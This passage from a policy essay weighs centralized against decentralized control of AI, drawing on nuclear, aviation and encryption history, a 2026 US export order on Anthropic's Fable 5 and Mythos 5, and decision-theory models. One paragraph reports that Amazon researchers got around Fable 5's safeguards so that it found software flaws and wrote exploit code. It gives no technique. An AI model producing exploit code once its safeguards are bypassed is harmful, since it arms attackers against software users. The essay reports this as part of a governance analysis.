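- accidents: the harm the technology does under the controller, relative to how much people use it
- leaks and thefts: how often dangerous knowledge or material escapes
- delay: how much useful work the controller blocks or postpones
- abuse: how often officials use their powers for something other than safety
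- return: whether the controller gives up powers that it no longer needs

An institution that controls a dangerous technology can improve its record on one measure by doing worse on another. An aviation agency could prevent all plane crashes by banning flights, but then no one could travel by air. Counts of crashes and flights therefore can't be combined into an overall grade until someone decides how much each matters.

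### Nuclear materials

The most ambitious plan for central control never took effect. In March 1946, a US State Department committee proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant able to make bomb material. The committee thought inspection alone would fail, because a country could switch its own plants from reactor fuel to weapons. If countries were barred from running such plants, the discovery of one under national control would itself be a warning. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations that June, added a condition that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for violations.

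Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would give up its atomic bombs only once international controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. A UN commission endorsed the plan by ten votes to none in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not work without Soviet consent. Centralizers can call this a missed chance, and decentralizers can call it proof that rivals won't hand over a decisive technology. Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb, so perhaps no version of the plan would have succeeded.

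From January 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency, had a monopoly within the United States on fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, and owned the plants that made it. The worst leak had already happened under the Army, when the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence the design of the plutonium bomb in 1945. In July 1949 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

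The AEC's record on safety and abuse was poor. Its tests in Nevada spread radioactive iodine across the country. Steven Simon, André Bouville and Charles Land estimated in *American Scientist* in 2006 that this fallout might cause about 49,000 thyroid cancers, with a range of 11,300 to 212,000. A presidential committee reported in 1995 that federal agencies had sponsored nearly 4,000 radiation experiments on people between 1944 and 1974. An AEC memo from 1947 had ordered staff to withhold documents about such experiments that might have an "adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". In 1954 the AEC stripped the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer of his security clearance, in a process that the Department of Energy disowned in 2022.

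Congress dismantled the monopoly gradually. In 1954 it let private companies build reactors, which left the AEC both promoting and regulating the industry. In 1974 Congress abolished the agency and gave its regulatory role to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A similar conflict could arise in AI. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, notes that OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5% stake, and warns that a government may be less willing to investigate a company it partly owns.

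The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths since 1971, mostly by replacing coal, so building fewer reactors probably led to more deaths. But the commission was not responsible for all of them, because high interest rates and slow growth in electricity demand had led companies to cancel many orders before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

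The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has much less power than the agency Bernard Baruch proposed in 1946. It inspects material that countries declare and reports violations, but it cannot punish violators. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and let the IAEA verify that it had done so.

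The IAEA has failed both to detect a secret weapons programme and to stop one it had detected. Its inspectors regularly visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre, but learned only after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at that site. The agency responded in 1997 with a stronger type of inspection agreement, which countries can choose whether to sign. In North Korea, its analysts found inconsistencies in the country's account of its plutonium in 1992, but the agency couldn't stop the programme, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. An international AI inspectorate could fail in either way, and better measurement would fix only the failure to detect.

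### Civil aviation

Aviation is the strongest example for advocates of centralized AI governance. After two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people, Congress created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, pilots and airlines. A UN body sets minimum standards for international flights. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra reported in the *Journal of Air Transport Management* in 2024 that a passenger's risk of dying fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a 39-fold improvement.

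Aviation had other safeguards besides its regulator, however. A separate board investigates American crashes and publishes its findings. It cannot write rules, so it has none of its own to defend. Since 1976 NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, has collected confidential reports of near misses. In 1996, after a crash in Florida killed 110 people, Congress also removed the FAA's duty to promote the industry.

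The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show the danger of a regulator relying on the company it regulates. By 2018 the FAA was letting Boeing's own employees do most of the work of certifying its aircraft. A 737 MAX crashed that October, killing 189 people. An internal FAA analysis then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots but kept the aircraft flying. A second crash killed 157 people in March 2019. China grounded the aircraft the next day and Europe followed, but the United States waited until 13 March. Although countries had agreed on common standards, each could still ground the aircraft on its own, and that power probably saved lives.

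Aviation also had a regulator, the Civil Aeronautics Board, that mostly protected existing airlines. The board set American air fares and routes, and between 1950 and 1974 it granted none of the 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled airlines. It closed at the end of 1984, as part of the deregulation that began in 1978. Safety regulation continued after the board closed, so an AI law could in principle require safety tests without giving the tester any say over who may compete.

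### Encryption exports in the 1990s

Until the mid-1990s, US law treated encryption software as a munition. Companies could easily get permission to export it only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter. Trying every 40-bit key takes 2⁴⁰ attempts, about a trillion, and each extra bit doubles the number. The 128-bit keys available to Americans would take 2⁸⁸ times as long. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 networked computers.

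US export controls on encryption largely failed to contain it. Phil Zimmermann released his encryption program PGP in 1991, and it spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years but brought no charges. By 1999 a team at George Washington University had counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries. The government relaxed the rules in stages and in January 2000 let companies sell strong encryption to most foreign buyers after a single review.

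The delay also had an unexpected consequence. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force connections to many websites to use the weak keys of the 1990s, because the software still supported them. About a third of secure sites with trusted certificates were vulnerable at the time.

US export controls on encryption are the decentralizers' best case, but the public evidence leaves out the controls' possible benefits. They may have let the National Security Agency read foreign messages for years longer than it otherwise could have, and the agency has never published what it learned. A committee of the US National Research Council examined the policy in 1996, and most of its members received classified briefings. It concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm and that the public could debate the issue sensibly without the classified information. The government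 did give the power back, which counts in its favour, although lawsuits, industry lobbying and foreign products had left little of that power by then.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The encryption rules eventually moved into the Commerce Department's export regulations, which the department used for its first action against an AI model. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to selected partners for defensive security work.

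On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

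A report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards prompted the order. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that all eight other models Anthropic tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. If so, the order did not keep anyone from gaining a new ability. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and the government has not published an analysis to compare with it. The administration said Anthropic had failed to take Amazon's concerns seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

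On 26 June the department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after it became unavailable, with a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often, so some of the disruption has continued since the order ended.

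The legal basis was shaky. The letter used an "is informed" notice, which tells one company privately that it now needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department cited a rule about military intelligence in a few countries but applied the order to all foreigners. The order also depended on treating a foreigner's use of the model as a "release" of its technology, although users see only its answers, not its weights. The department could reply that rivals can distil a model from those answers, but its rules don't treat potential access as a release, and they exempt compiled programs, which a determined person can also reverse-engineer.

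Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, told Congress in July that no other agency had formally reviewed the order and that the rules did not require such a review. He denied that the order was based on a phone call and said the government had assessed the risks itself. He also said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", S&P Global (2026) reported. This suggests that companies may feel pressure to take part in the voluntary framework for testing models before release.

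The known facts about the US government's export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 model fit an honest but hasty decision better than an abuse of power to pursue a vendetta, though they don't exclude a mixture of motives. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, by Ghaffary and Eastland, reports that Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon, which had moved in March to label the company a supply-chain risk after contract talks failed. But the complaint behind the restrictions came from Amazon, OpenAI also had to limit a release, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that the administration wanted the controls lifted as soon as possible, according to InfoQ (2026). The government's letter is private, so outsiders have little else to go on.

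### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September, is much weaker than the June order. It asks each company to build four layers of control:

- monitoring of its models during training and use, including for unintended hacking
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
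- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The Accord adds no legal duties, although its text says "it may make sense to codify these steps". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not create a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The companies can therefore choose who examines them and how, which was part of the problem at Boeing. But the government can't abuse a new power if it doesn't receive one. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, it will include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

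On 3 December officials and the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 each company would set up its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for monitoring its models. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for their controls, and they "will aim to" have held a first board committee meeting, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Anyone could check these results if the companies report them.

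### Why the records settle less than they seem to

There are very few cases, and long success in one of them is weaker evidence than it appears. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war or terrorism since August 1945, which could reflect good control or luck. If the chance of use were the same every year, 81 years without use would still be compatible with an annual risk of up to 3.6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At 3.6% a year, the chance of at least one use in the next 30 years would be 67%.

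We also can't see what would have happened without the controller. Fewer countries have nuclear weapons than Kennedy feared, but the expense and American promises of defense probably stopped some allies from building bombs. Aircraft became safer partly because engines, radar and collision warnings improved. Encryption offers the best comparison because the American government lifted most of its controls and no obvious disaster followed, though intelligence agencies may have suffered losses they can't disclose.

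Secrecy makes young institutions look better than they are. The Soviet Union hid a disastrous 1957 explosion of nuclear waste at its Mayak plant for three decades. It was also one of only two countries that held the world's official smallpox stocks after the disease was eradicated. According to Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme who left for the United States in 1992, it was making the virus as a weapon as well. Before that came out, smallpox would have been another good case for centralizers.

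A simple model shows the size of the problem. Suppose that failures happen at a steady rate and that each becomes public after a random delay averaging d years. After T years, the share of failures that the public knows about is:

share known = 1 − (d/T) × (1 − e^(−T/d))

If the average delay is 20 years, the public will know about only 12% of the failures after five years, and 48% after 30. If a law cuts the delay to one year, the share after five years rises to 80%. We could therefore learn very little from a secretive AI controller's first five years, while one that had to disclose its failures could earn trust much sooner.

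The early signs on AI are mixed. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, but CAISI released its joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still asking the administration to show Congress and the public its framework for reviewing models.

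### Choosing which record to use

People who predict how a central controller of AI would perform have to choose a reference class, the past cases they think AI resembles, and their predictions depend heavily on that choice. The economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett, for example, proposed nationalising parts of the AI industry because they saw AI, like nuclear technology, as useful and potentially catastrophic. The Business Times' *Who should own AI?* replies that guards can fence in uranium but not code that is already on millions of laptops. It concedes that the comparison holds better for the few most capable models, and it recommends testing high-risk AI systems before release, as regulators do with drugs.

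Part of the dispute is factual, since one can check whether a technology is easy to copy, how many people can make it and whether a failure is reversible. An unpublished model resembles uranium fairly closely because it sits on a few guarded servers. Once the developer publishes the weights, it is much more like the encryption software PGP.

Two people could agree on every similarity between AI and earlier technologies and still pick different cases to compare, because they also have to decide which similarities matter. Someone who chooses nuclear weapons is usually thinking about the worst possible accident, while someone who chooses encryption is usually thinking about a government that stops people from using a tool they have a right to use. Each has already decided which harm to count most heavily. The choice of cases can then make a value judgement look like a forecast, as in "central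 control has failed before".

The grade people give a single record also depends on what they compare it with. Nine nuclear-armed countries is a success if the alternative was 20, but not if the aim was none. Before anyone weighs 4,000 radiation experiments against that result, there is a factual question to answer, which is whether the abuse was necessary for control. It probably wasn't, since a monopoly on fissile material doesn't require secret experiments on patients. Much of what the two sides treat as a trade-off between safety and freedom may likewise be the result of bad design.

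The simplest remedy is to choose the cases before looking at how they turned out. A centralizer and a decentralizer could agree on a list of features, such as potential for mass casualties, ease of copying and heavy civilian use, and then include every technology that has at least two of them. If the conclusion changes when they drop one case, they should trust it less.

### Results to watch for

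The Accord will give the first results. If all six companies have named their auditors by the end of January 2027, and at least one auditor publishes a serious criticism by the end of 2027 and the company then fixes the problem, decentralizers should become more confident that outside oversight can work. If every report stays private, or every report is clean while companies keep disclosing incidents like those of last summer, centralizers should stop treating the Accord as a step towards real control.

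The next order to withdraw a model will be more informative. It would count in the government's favour if it acted under a statute, if it published its reasons within 30 days, and if independent tests showed that the model could do something dangerous that public models couldn't. The test results could quickly separate needed orders from false alarms. An agency that is wrong one time in ten would have less than a 1% chance of making at least three mistakes in its first five orders, while an agency that is wrong half the time would have a 50% chance. Three false alarms in the first five orders should therefore lower centralizers' confidence a great deal, despite the small sample.

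Early government access also gives thieves a new target. A confirmed theft of a leading model's weights from a government reviewer or its contractors before 2030 would count seriously against central review, and more so if the public learned of it from a journalist. Handling dozens of models without a known theft would be only mild evidence in the reviewers' favour, because a good spy might leave no trace.

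Abuse will be the hardest of the five to measure with so few cases. An inspector general or congressional committee could check whether officials held up releases longer for developers who were in a dispute with the administration at the time than for other developers with similarly serious findings. If the developers in disputes waited twice as long, centralizers should accept that the controller was punishing its critics.

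Any law that makes testing compulsory should also state when the power expires. The encryption controls ended and the AEC lost its monopoly because courts, companies and Congress were strong enough to resist. If Congress renews an AI licensing power only after a public review, or lets part of it lapse, decentralizers should worry less that emergency powers become permanent. If officials extend it year after year without publishing any evidence, the decentralizers' fear will look justified even if no accident has happened. People who object to unchecked power even when officials use it well would want the expiry date either way.

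## Models of how the same probabilities lead to different choices

Two people can agree on the evidence about attacks, diffusion, competition and institutions, and on the probability of every outcome, and still disagree about centralizing AI. They may weigh the outcomes differently, dislike gambles to different degrees, or follow different rules when nobody trusts the probabilities. Economists and philosophers have modelled all three differences. How people weigh the outcomes probably matters most in this dispute. Centralizing and not centralizing both carry some chance of disaster, so caution alone doesn't favour either.

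### The break-even ratio

Suppose that centralizing AI governance lowers the chance of a misuse catastrophe by a and raises the chance of entrenched tyranny by b. Let M be how bad the catastrophe would be and T how bad the tyranny would be, on the same scale. Centralizing removes expected harm of aM and adds expected harm of bT, so it is worth doing if:

aM > bT, which is the same as T/M < a/b

The break-even ratio is a/b. Centralizing stops being worth it for anyone who judges entrenched tyranny to be more than a/b times as bad as a misuse catastrophe.

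Ana and Ben, the centralizer and decentralizer in the earlier example, disagreed about the chance of an attack. Suppose they now agree, using invented numbers, that centralizing would cut the chance of a misuse catastrophe by 3 percentage points and raise the chance of tyranny by 2. The break-even ratio is 1.5, meaning that centralizing is better only if tyranny is less than 1.5 times as bad as a misuse catastrophe. Ana thinks the two are equally bad, so she centralizes. Ben thinks tyranny is three times as bad, so he doesn't. Because they already agree on the probabilities, further agreement about them can't resolve the dispute.

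New evidence could still change either mind by changing the estimates they share:

| | Ana (tyranny equally bad) | Ben (tyranny three times as bad) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice at a = 3 points, b = 2 points | Centralize | Don't centralize |
| Switches if a changes and b stays at 2 | a falls below 2 points | a rises above 6 points |
| Switches if b changes and a stays at 3 | b rises above 3 points | b falls below 1 point |

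Ben's choice would change if his estimates moved by a factor of two, and Ana's if hers moved by a factor of 1.5. Nobody can estimate such small changes in the probabilities of such rare events that precisely. If a and b could each be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the break-even ratio could be anywhere from 0.4 to 6, which includes both Ana's ratio and Ben's. Research on a and b is therefore still worth doing, even though Ana and Ben currently disagree only about values.

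The sum leaves out some effects that could be just as large. A catastrophe might lead to tyranny if a frightened public accepted emergency powers that never ended. If a third of misuse catastrophes led to tyranny, preventing 3 points of catastrophe would also prevent 1 point of tyranny. The net value of b would fall to 1, the break-even ratio would rise to 3, and Ben would be undecided. Central control might also delay cures and other benefits, which would count against it. If Ana thought the delay was as bad as 1 point of catastrophe risk, the break-even ratio would fall to 1 and she would be undecided.

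The judgment that tyranny is three times as bad also depends partly on facts. Suppose that a misuse catastrophe would kill 100 million people who would each have lived another 40 years, for a loss of 4 billion years of life. Suppose also that a worldwide tyranny would make each year 10% less worth living for 8 billion people, which is equivalent to losing 0.8 billion years of life per year. At a break-even ratio of 1.5, centralizing stops being worth it if the tyranny would last longer than 7.5 years. If the tyranny made each year only 1% less worth living, that threshold would be 75 years. How long a tyranny would last is a forecast, which historians and political scientists could help make. How much worse it would make life is partly a value judgment. So before concluding that they have different values, Ana and Ben should check whether they are imagining tyrannies of the same length.

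Some people will reject this calculation because they think unchecked power is wrong even if it makes nobody's life worse. Others will say that life-years cannot be weighed against freedom at all, so they have no ratio to report.

### Caution about gambles

Ana and Ben differ over how bad the outcomes are. People can also differ in risk tolerance, which is how much chance of a bad outcome they accept for a given gain. The standard theory, expected utility, doesn't treat risk tolerance as a separate factor. It multiplies the utility of each outcome (its value to the person) by its probability and adds up the results. Under this theory, a person can be cautious about money only because each extra dollar is worth less to them than the last.

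The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks that this leaves something out. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, adds a risk function r(p), which is the weight someone gives to a benefit that they have a probability p of getting. If a gamble's outcomes have utilities u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on, from worst to best, its value is:

u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …

Here p₂ is the chance of doing at least as well as the second outcome, p₃ of doing at least as well as the third, and so on. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the person gives uncertain benefits less weight than they would get under expected utility.

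Suppose one option gives a 90% chance of 100 units of utility and otherwise nothing, while another gives a certain 85. An expected utility maximizer takes the gamble because its average is 90. Someone who weights the probability p by r(p) = p² values the gamble at 0.9² × 100 = 81, so they take the 85. The two people agree on the utilities and the probability, but weight the probability differently. If r(p) = pᵏ, a person prefers the certain 85 when k is above about 1.54.

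Some choices seem hard to explain without something like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes an example from the economist Maurice Allais. Offered a 10% chance of $5 million or an 11% chance of $1 million, most people take the chance of $5 million. They also prefer a certain $1 million to an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. No set of utilities makes both choices maximize expected utility, but both are consistent with r(p) = p² if $5 million is worth between about 1.2 and 3 times as much to the person as $1 million.

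People often assume that a cautious person would want AI under central control. That is true only if decentralizing is the gamble:

| Which policy is the gamble (90% chance of 100, 10% chance of 0) | Which policy gives a certain 85 | Choice if r(p) = p | Choice if r(p) = p² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decentralizing, because of misuse | Centralizing | Decentralize | Centralize |
| Centralizing, because of tyranny | Decentralizing | Centralize | Decentralize |

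The same attitude toward risk supports opposite policies depending on which policy has the wider spread of outcomes, and that is a factual question.

More realistically, both policies are gambles. Suppose that under decentralized control the chance of a misuse catastrophe is 10% and the chance of tyranny is 5%, and that centralizing changes these to 7% and 7%. The changes are the same as in Ana and Ben's case, so with ordinary expected utility the break-even ratio is 1.5. With r(p) = p² it is 1.45, and with r(p) = p³ it is 1.41. Caution pushes slightly against centralizing because it puts extra weight on the worst outcome, which is tyranny for anyone whose ratio is above 1. But this effect is tiny compared with the difference between Ana's ratio and Ben's. When both policies have about the same chance of ending badly, a person's attitude to risk has little effect on which one they choose.

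Philosophers disagree about whether such an attitude is rational at all. Pettigrew (2020) argues in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* that the standard theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. One way is to describe outcomes more fully, so that getting nothing after turning down a certain million includes the regret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a more practical worry, that people who weight risk in this way will sometimes turn down free information. A cautious person could then have a consistent reason to refuse a free AI safety trial. Someone who refuses evidence may be defending an identity, as in the experiments on guns, or may just have an unusual attitude to risk.

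### Growth against extinction

The best-known economic model of how much AI risk to accept compares faster growth with the chance of human extinction. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts with a simple version. Running advanced AI makes consumption grow by g = 10% a year, but each year of running it carries a chance δ of killing everyone. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For an average American, Jones puts it at about 6, because a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000 a year. One more year of AI costs δ × v and brings g, so society should run the AI until:

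v = g / δ

The value of life rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. The rate of increase depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which sets how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as consumption grows. If someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them when γ is 1, a quarter as much when γ is 2 and an eighth as much when γ is 3.

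If δ is 1%, society should stop when v reaches 10. With γ = 1, consumption has to grow 55-fold first, which takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of about 33%. With γ = 2, consumption has to grow by only 57%, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4% risk. With γ = 3, the risk is 2%. But if δ is 2%, society should stop at once whatever γ is, because the expected harm from another year of AI already exceeds the benefit. Jones says that both values of δ are "completely made up". Still, when utility has little curvature, a modest factual disagreement can lead to very different choices. A person with γ = 1 would run the AI for 40 years if the yearly risk is 1%, but not at all if it is 2%.

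Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-off risk when people adopt the technology. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting for three kinds of benefit.

| Curvature of utility (γ) | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year, and death rates halve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
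| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Infinite consumption adds so little in the lower rows because utility has a ceiling when γ is above 1. Longer lives don't run into this ceiling because they are in the same units as the risk, life and death. Giving future generations more weight can raise or lower the acceptable risk. For γ = 2 and infinite consumption, lowering the discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't extend lives, because more future is at stake. If AI halves death rates, lowering the discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because the longer lives go to far more people.

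Three people who all put the chance of extinction at 5% could make different choices. If AI's only benefit were economic growth, one with γ near 1 would go ahead, one with γ = 2 would narrowly refuse, and one with γ = 3 would firmly refuse. If all three believed that AI would also halve death rates, they would all go ahead. Their disagreement therefore depends on a factual question, whether AI would halve death rates, even though it looks like a dispute about values.

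Curvature is partly factual, since researchers can study how people's satisfaction rises with income and how much they pay for insurance. But whether a society should use the same curve to decide about everyone's survival is a value judgment. The risk a person should accept also depends on their income. With γ = 2, the highest yearly risk worth taking for 10% growth is about 1.7% for someone with average American consumption, 4% for someone with half as much and 0.8% for someone with twice as much. A governing body whose members came from rich countries might therefore refuse risks that poorer people would accept.

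The model bears on centralization, though it doesn't cover who controls the AI, because someone who concludes that the risk is too high will want somebody to be able to stop every developer. That person still needs the break-even ratio to decide whether the benefits of that power outweigh its dangers.

Jones also leaves out safety research and the option of waiting until the risk falls. And the model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of people, which many would reject. If extinction is worse, the acceptable risk is lower. A journal published a version of the paper as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). A forum post that extends the model adds the option of pausing. In August 2025 its author reported that an error in the original code had kept it from finding the best pause, and that some pauses are worthwhile in the corrected model. Readers of the earlier version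 who understood the economics could therefore have agreed on a wrong answer.

### When the probabilities are in dispute

These calculations need probabilities, and experts' estimates of an AI catastrophe differ so much that in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the concerned group's initial median was 250 times the skeptics'. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that a single probability mixes up two kinds of uncertainty, randomness (like which face of a die will land on top) and ignorance (like not knowing what is on the faces).

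Suppose that you have seen three faces of a die, one with a star and two blank. You are certain of one star in six, so your Belief in a star, in Lohn's technical sense, is 1/6. Two faces are definitely blank, so its Plausibility is 4/6. If you guess from the faces you have seen, you will give its probability as 1/3. In the same way, an expert could split their view of a catastrophe into evidence for it, evidence against it and ignorance. The probability is the evidence for as a share of all the evidence. Lohn shows that the two groups could then have the same Belief:

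| | Evidence for catastrophe | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skeptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Concerned group | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% |

If these were their real views, they would be arguing about the case against catastrophe and about how much anyone knows. Lohn notes that their arguments suggest they also differed in Belief, but nobody asked them the questions that would show it.

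Combining experts' estimates raises another problem. Suppose one expert is 15% confident of a catastrophe and another 20%. If each treats the rest as ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If each instead counts all the rest against catastrophe, one standard rule gives a combined Belief of 4.2%, and another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn admits that having several rules with such different results is an important shortcoming. The extra questions take little effort to ask, though, and policymakers could ask them at the next hearing.

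Lohn's method describes uncertainty without recommending what to do about it. Decision theorists have proposed rules for that. The simplest, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, regardless of probabilities. Maximin can't settle whether to centralize AI, because a misuse catastrophe and a tyranny are both possible under either policy, so the worst outcomes are the same. Arguments that "we can't take any chance of a pandemic" or "we can't take any chance of a dictatorship" have the same problem, since neither policy removes either chance.

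A subtler rule, Γ-maximin, uses a range of probabilities. It works out the worst expected result within the range for each option, and picks the option for which this is least bad. Here are some invented ranges:

| | Decentralizing | Centralizing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a misuse catastrophe | 2% to 20% | 1% to 10% |
| Chance of entrenched tyranny | 1% to 4% | 2% to 10% |

If the high estimates can all be right together, Ana's worst expected harm is 20 + 4 = 24 for decentralizing and 10 + 10 = 20 for centralizing, so she centralizes. Ben gives tyranny three times the weight, which makes his figures 32 and 40, so he decentralizes. Suppose a historian persuades them that the chance of tyranny under central control could be as high as 15%, without changing anyone's best guess. Ana's figure for centralizing rises to 25, and she switches to decentralizing. The rule gives a lot of influence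 to the most extreme estimate that people take seriously.

One remedy is to admit only estimates that meet a minimum standard of reliability, though someone has to set the standard. Another is to take a weighted average of the worst and best cases. For someone who rates tyranny 1.5 times as bad, the worst case is 26 for decentralizing and 25 for centralizing, and the best case is 3.5 for decentralizing and 4 for centralizing. They will centralize if they look only at the worst case, and decentralize if they give the best case more than two-thirds of the weight. So people who agree on the facts and on how bad the outcomes are can also disagree because some are more optimistic than others. Better evidence would reduce this disagreement by narrowing the ranges.

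### What people say they accept

Pollsters have asked Americans many questions about AI this autumn, but they don't seem to have asked for the highest probability of disaster that people would accept. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, in which 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of other countries. It also reports that 55% thought slowing development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

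A Politico poll of about 2,100 adults in September allows a rough inference about risk tolerance. According to Kommersant's report on the poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, including 17% who thought it almost certain. Only 48% wanted to pause the development of advanced AI, and 31% wanted to continue. So at least 15% saw a moderate or greater risk but did not ask for a pause. Some of them may accept the risk, while others may hold the factual belief that a pause wouldn't work or that China would ignore it.

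These questions also let people ask for safety without giving anything up. The AI Policy Institute says it surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June for its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) because pollsters had rarely measured how people weigh AI oversight against its trade-offs. A survey could estimate people's break-even ratios by asking whether they favoured a policy that cut the chance of a mass-casualty attack by 3 percentage points and raised the chance of permanent one-party rule by 2, then varying the numbers until they changed their answer.

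General willingness to take risks seems to affect support for AI development. In *Support for AI Development* (2024), respondents rated their willingness on a scale from 0 to 10, and each extra point was associated with 0.2 points more agreement that AI development should continue. The most and least willing respondents would therefore differ by about two points on the agreement scale. This is a correlation, though, and people who enjoy risk may also think AI is less dangerous.

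There is less evidence on experts, because researchers usually ask them how likely a catastrophe is, not how likely it would have to be before they would stop. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 77% put an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly, but each respondent had to decide what "acceptable" meant.

### Limits expressed in numbers

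Other industries have explicit limits on acceptable risk, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives two examples. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million broadly acceptable.

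To compare the forecasts of AI catastrophe with the British limits, we can spread each forecast evenly over the years to 2100. The skeptics' final median of 0.12% becomes about 1 in 60,000 a year, which falls between the two limits. The concerned group's 20% becomes about 1 in 350 a year, nearly 30 times the level that British regulators call unacceptable. So the two groups could adopt the same limit and still disagree about whether AI meets it. The comparison favors AI, because the nuclear limits concern one person's death and the forecasts concern a catastrophe for humanity. Jones's limits are much looser. Even the 1.9% that someone with γ = 3 would accept is 190 times the British yearly maximum, though it is a one-off risk in exchange for an enormous benefit.

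AI developers mostly use thresholds based on what a model can do. Many also judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning how much risk it adds to a baseline, and *Open Problems* points out that they choose different baselines. If the baseline is the last model that anyone released, small increases compound. Ten releases that each raise the risk by 10% could each pass, but together they would raise it to about 2.6 times its original level.

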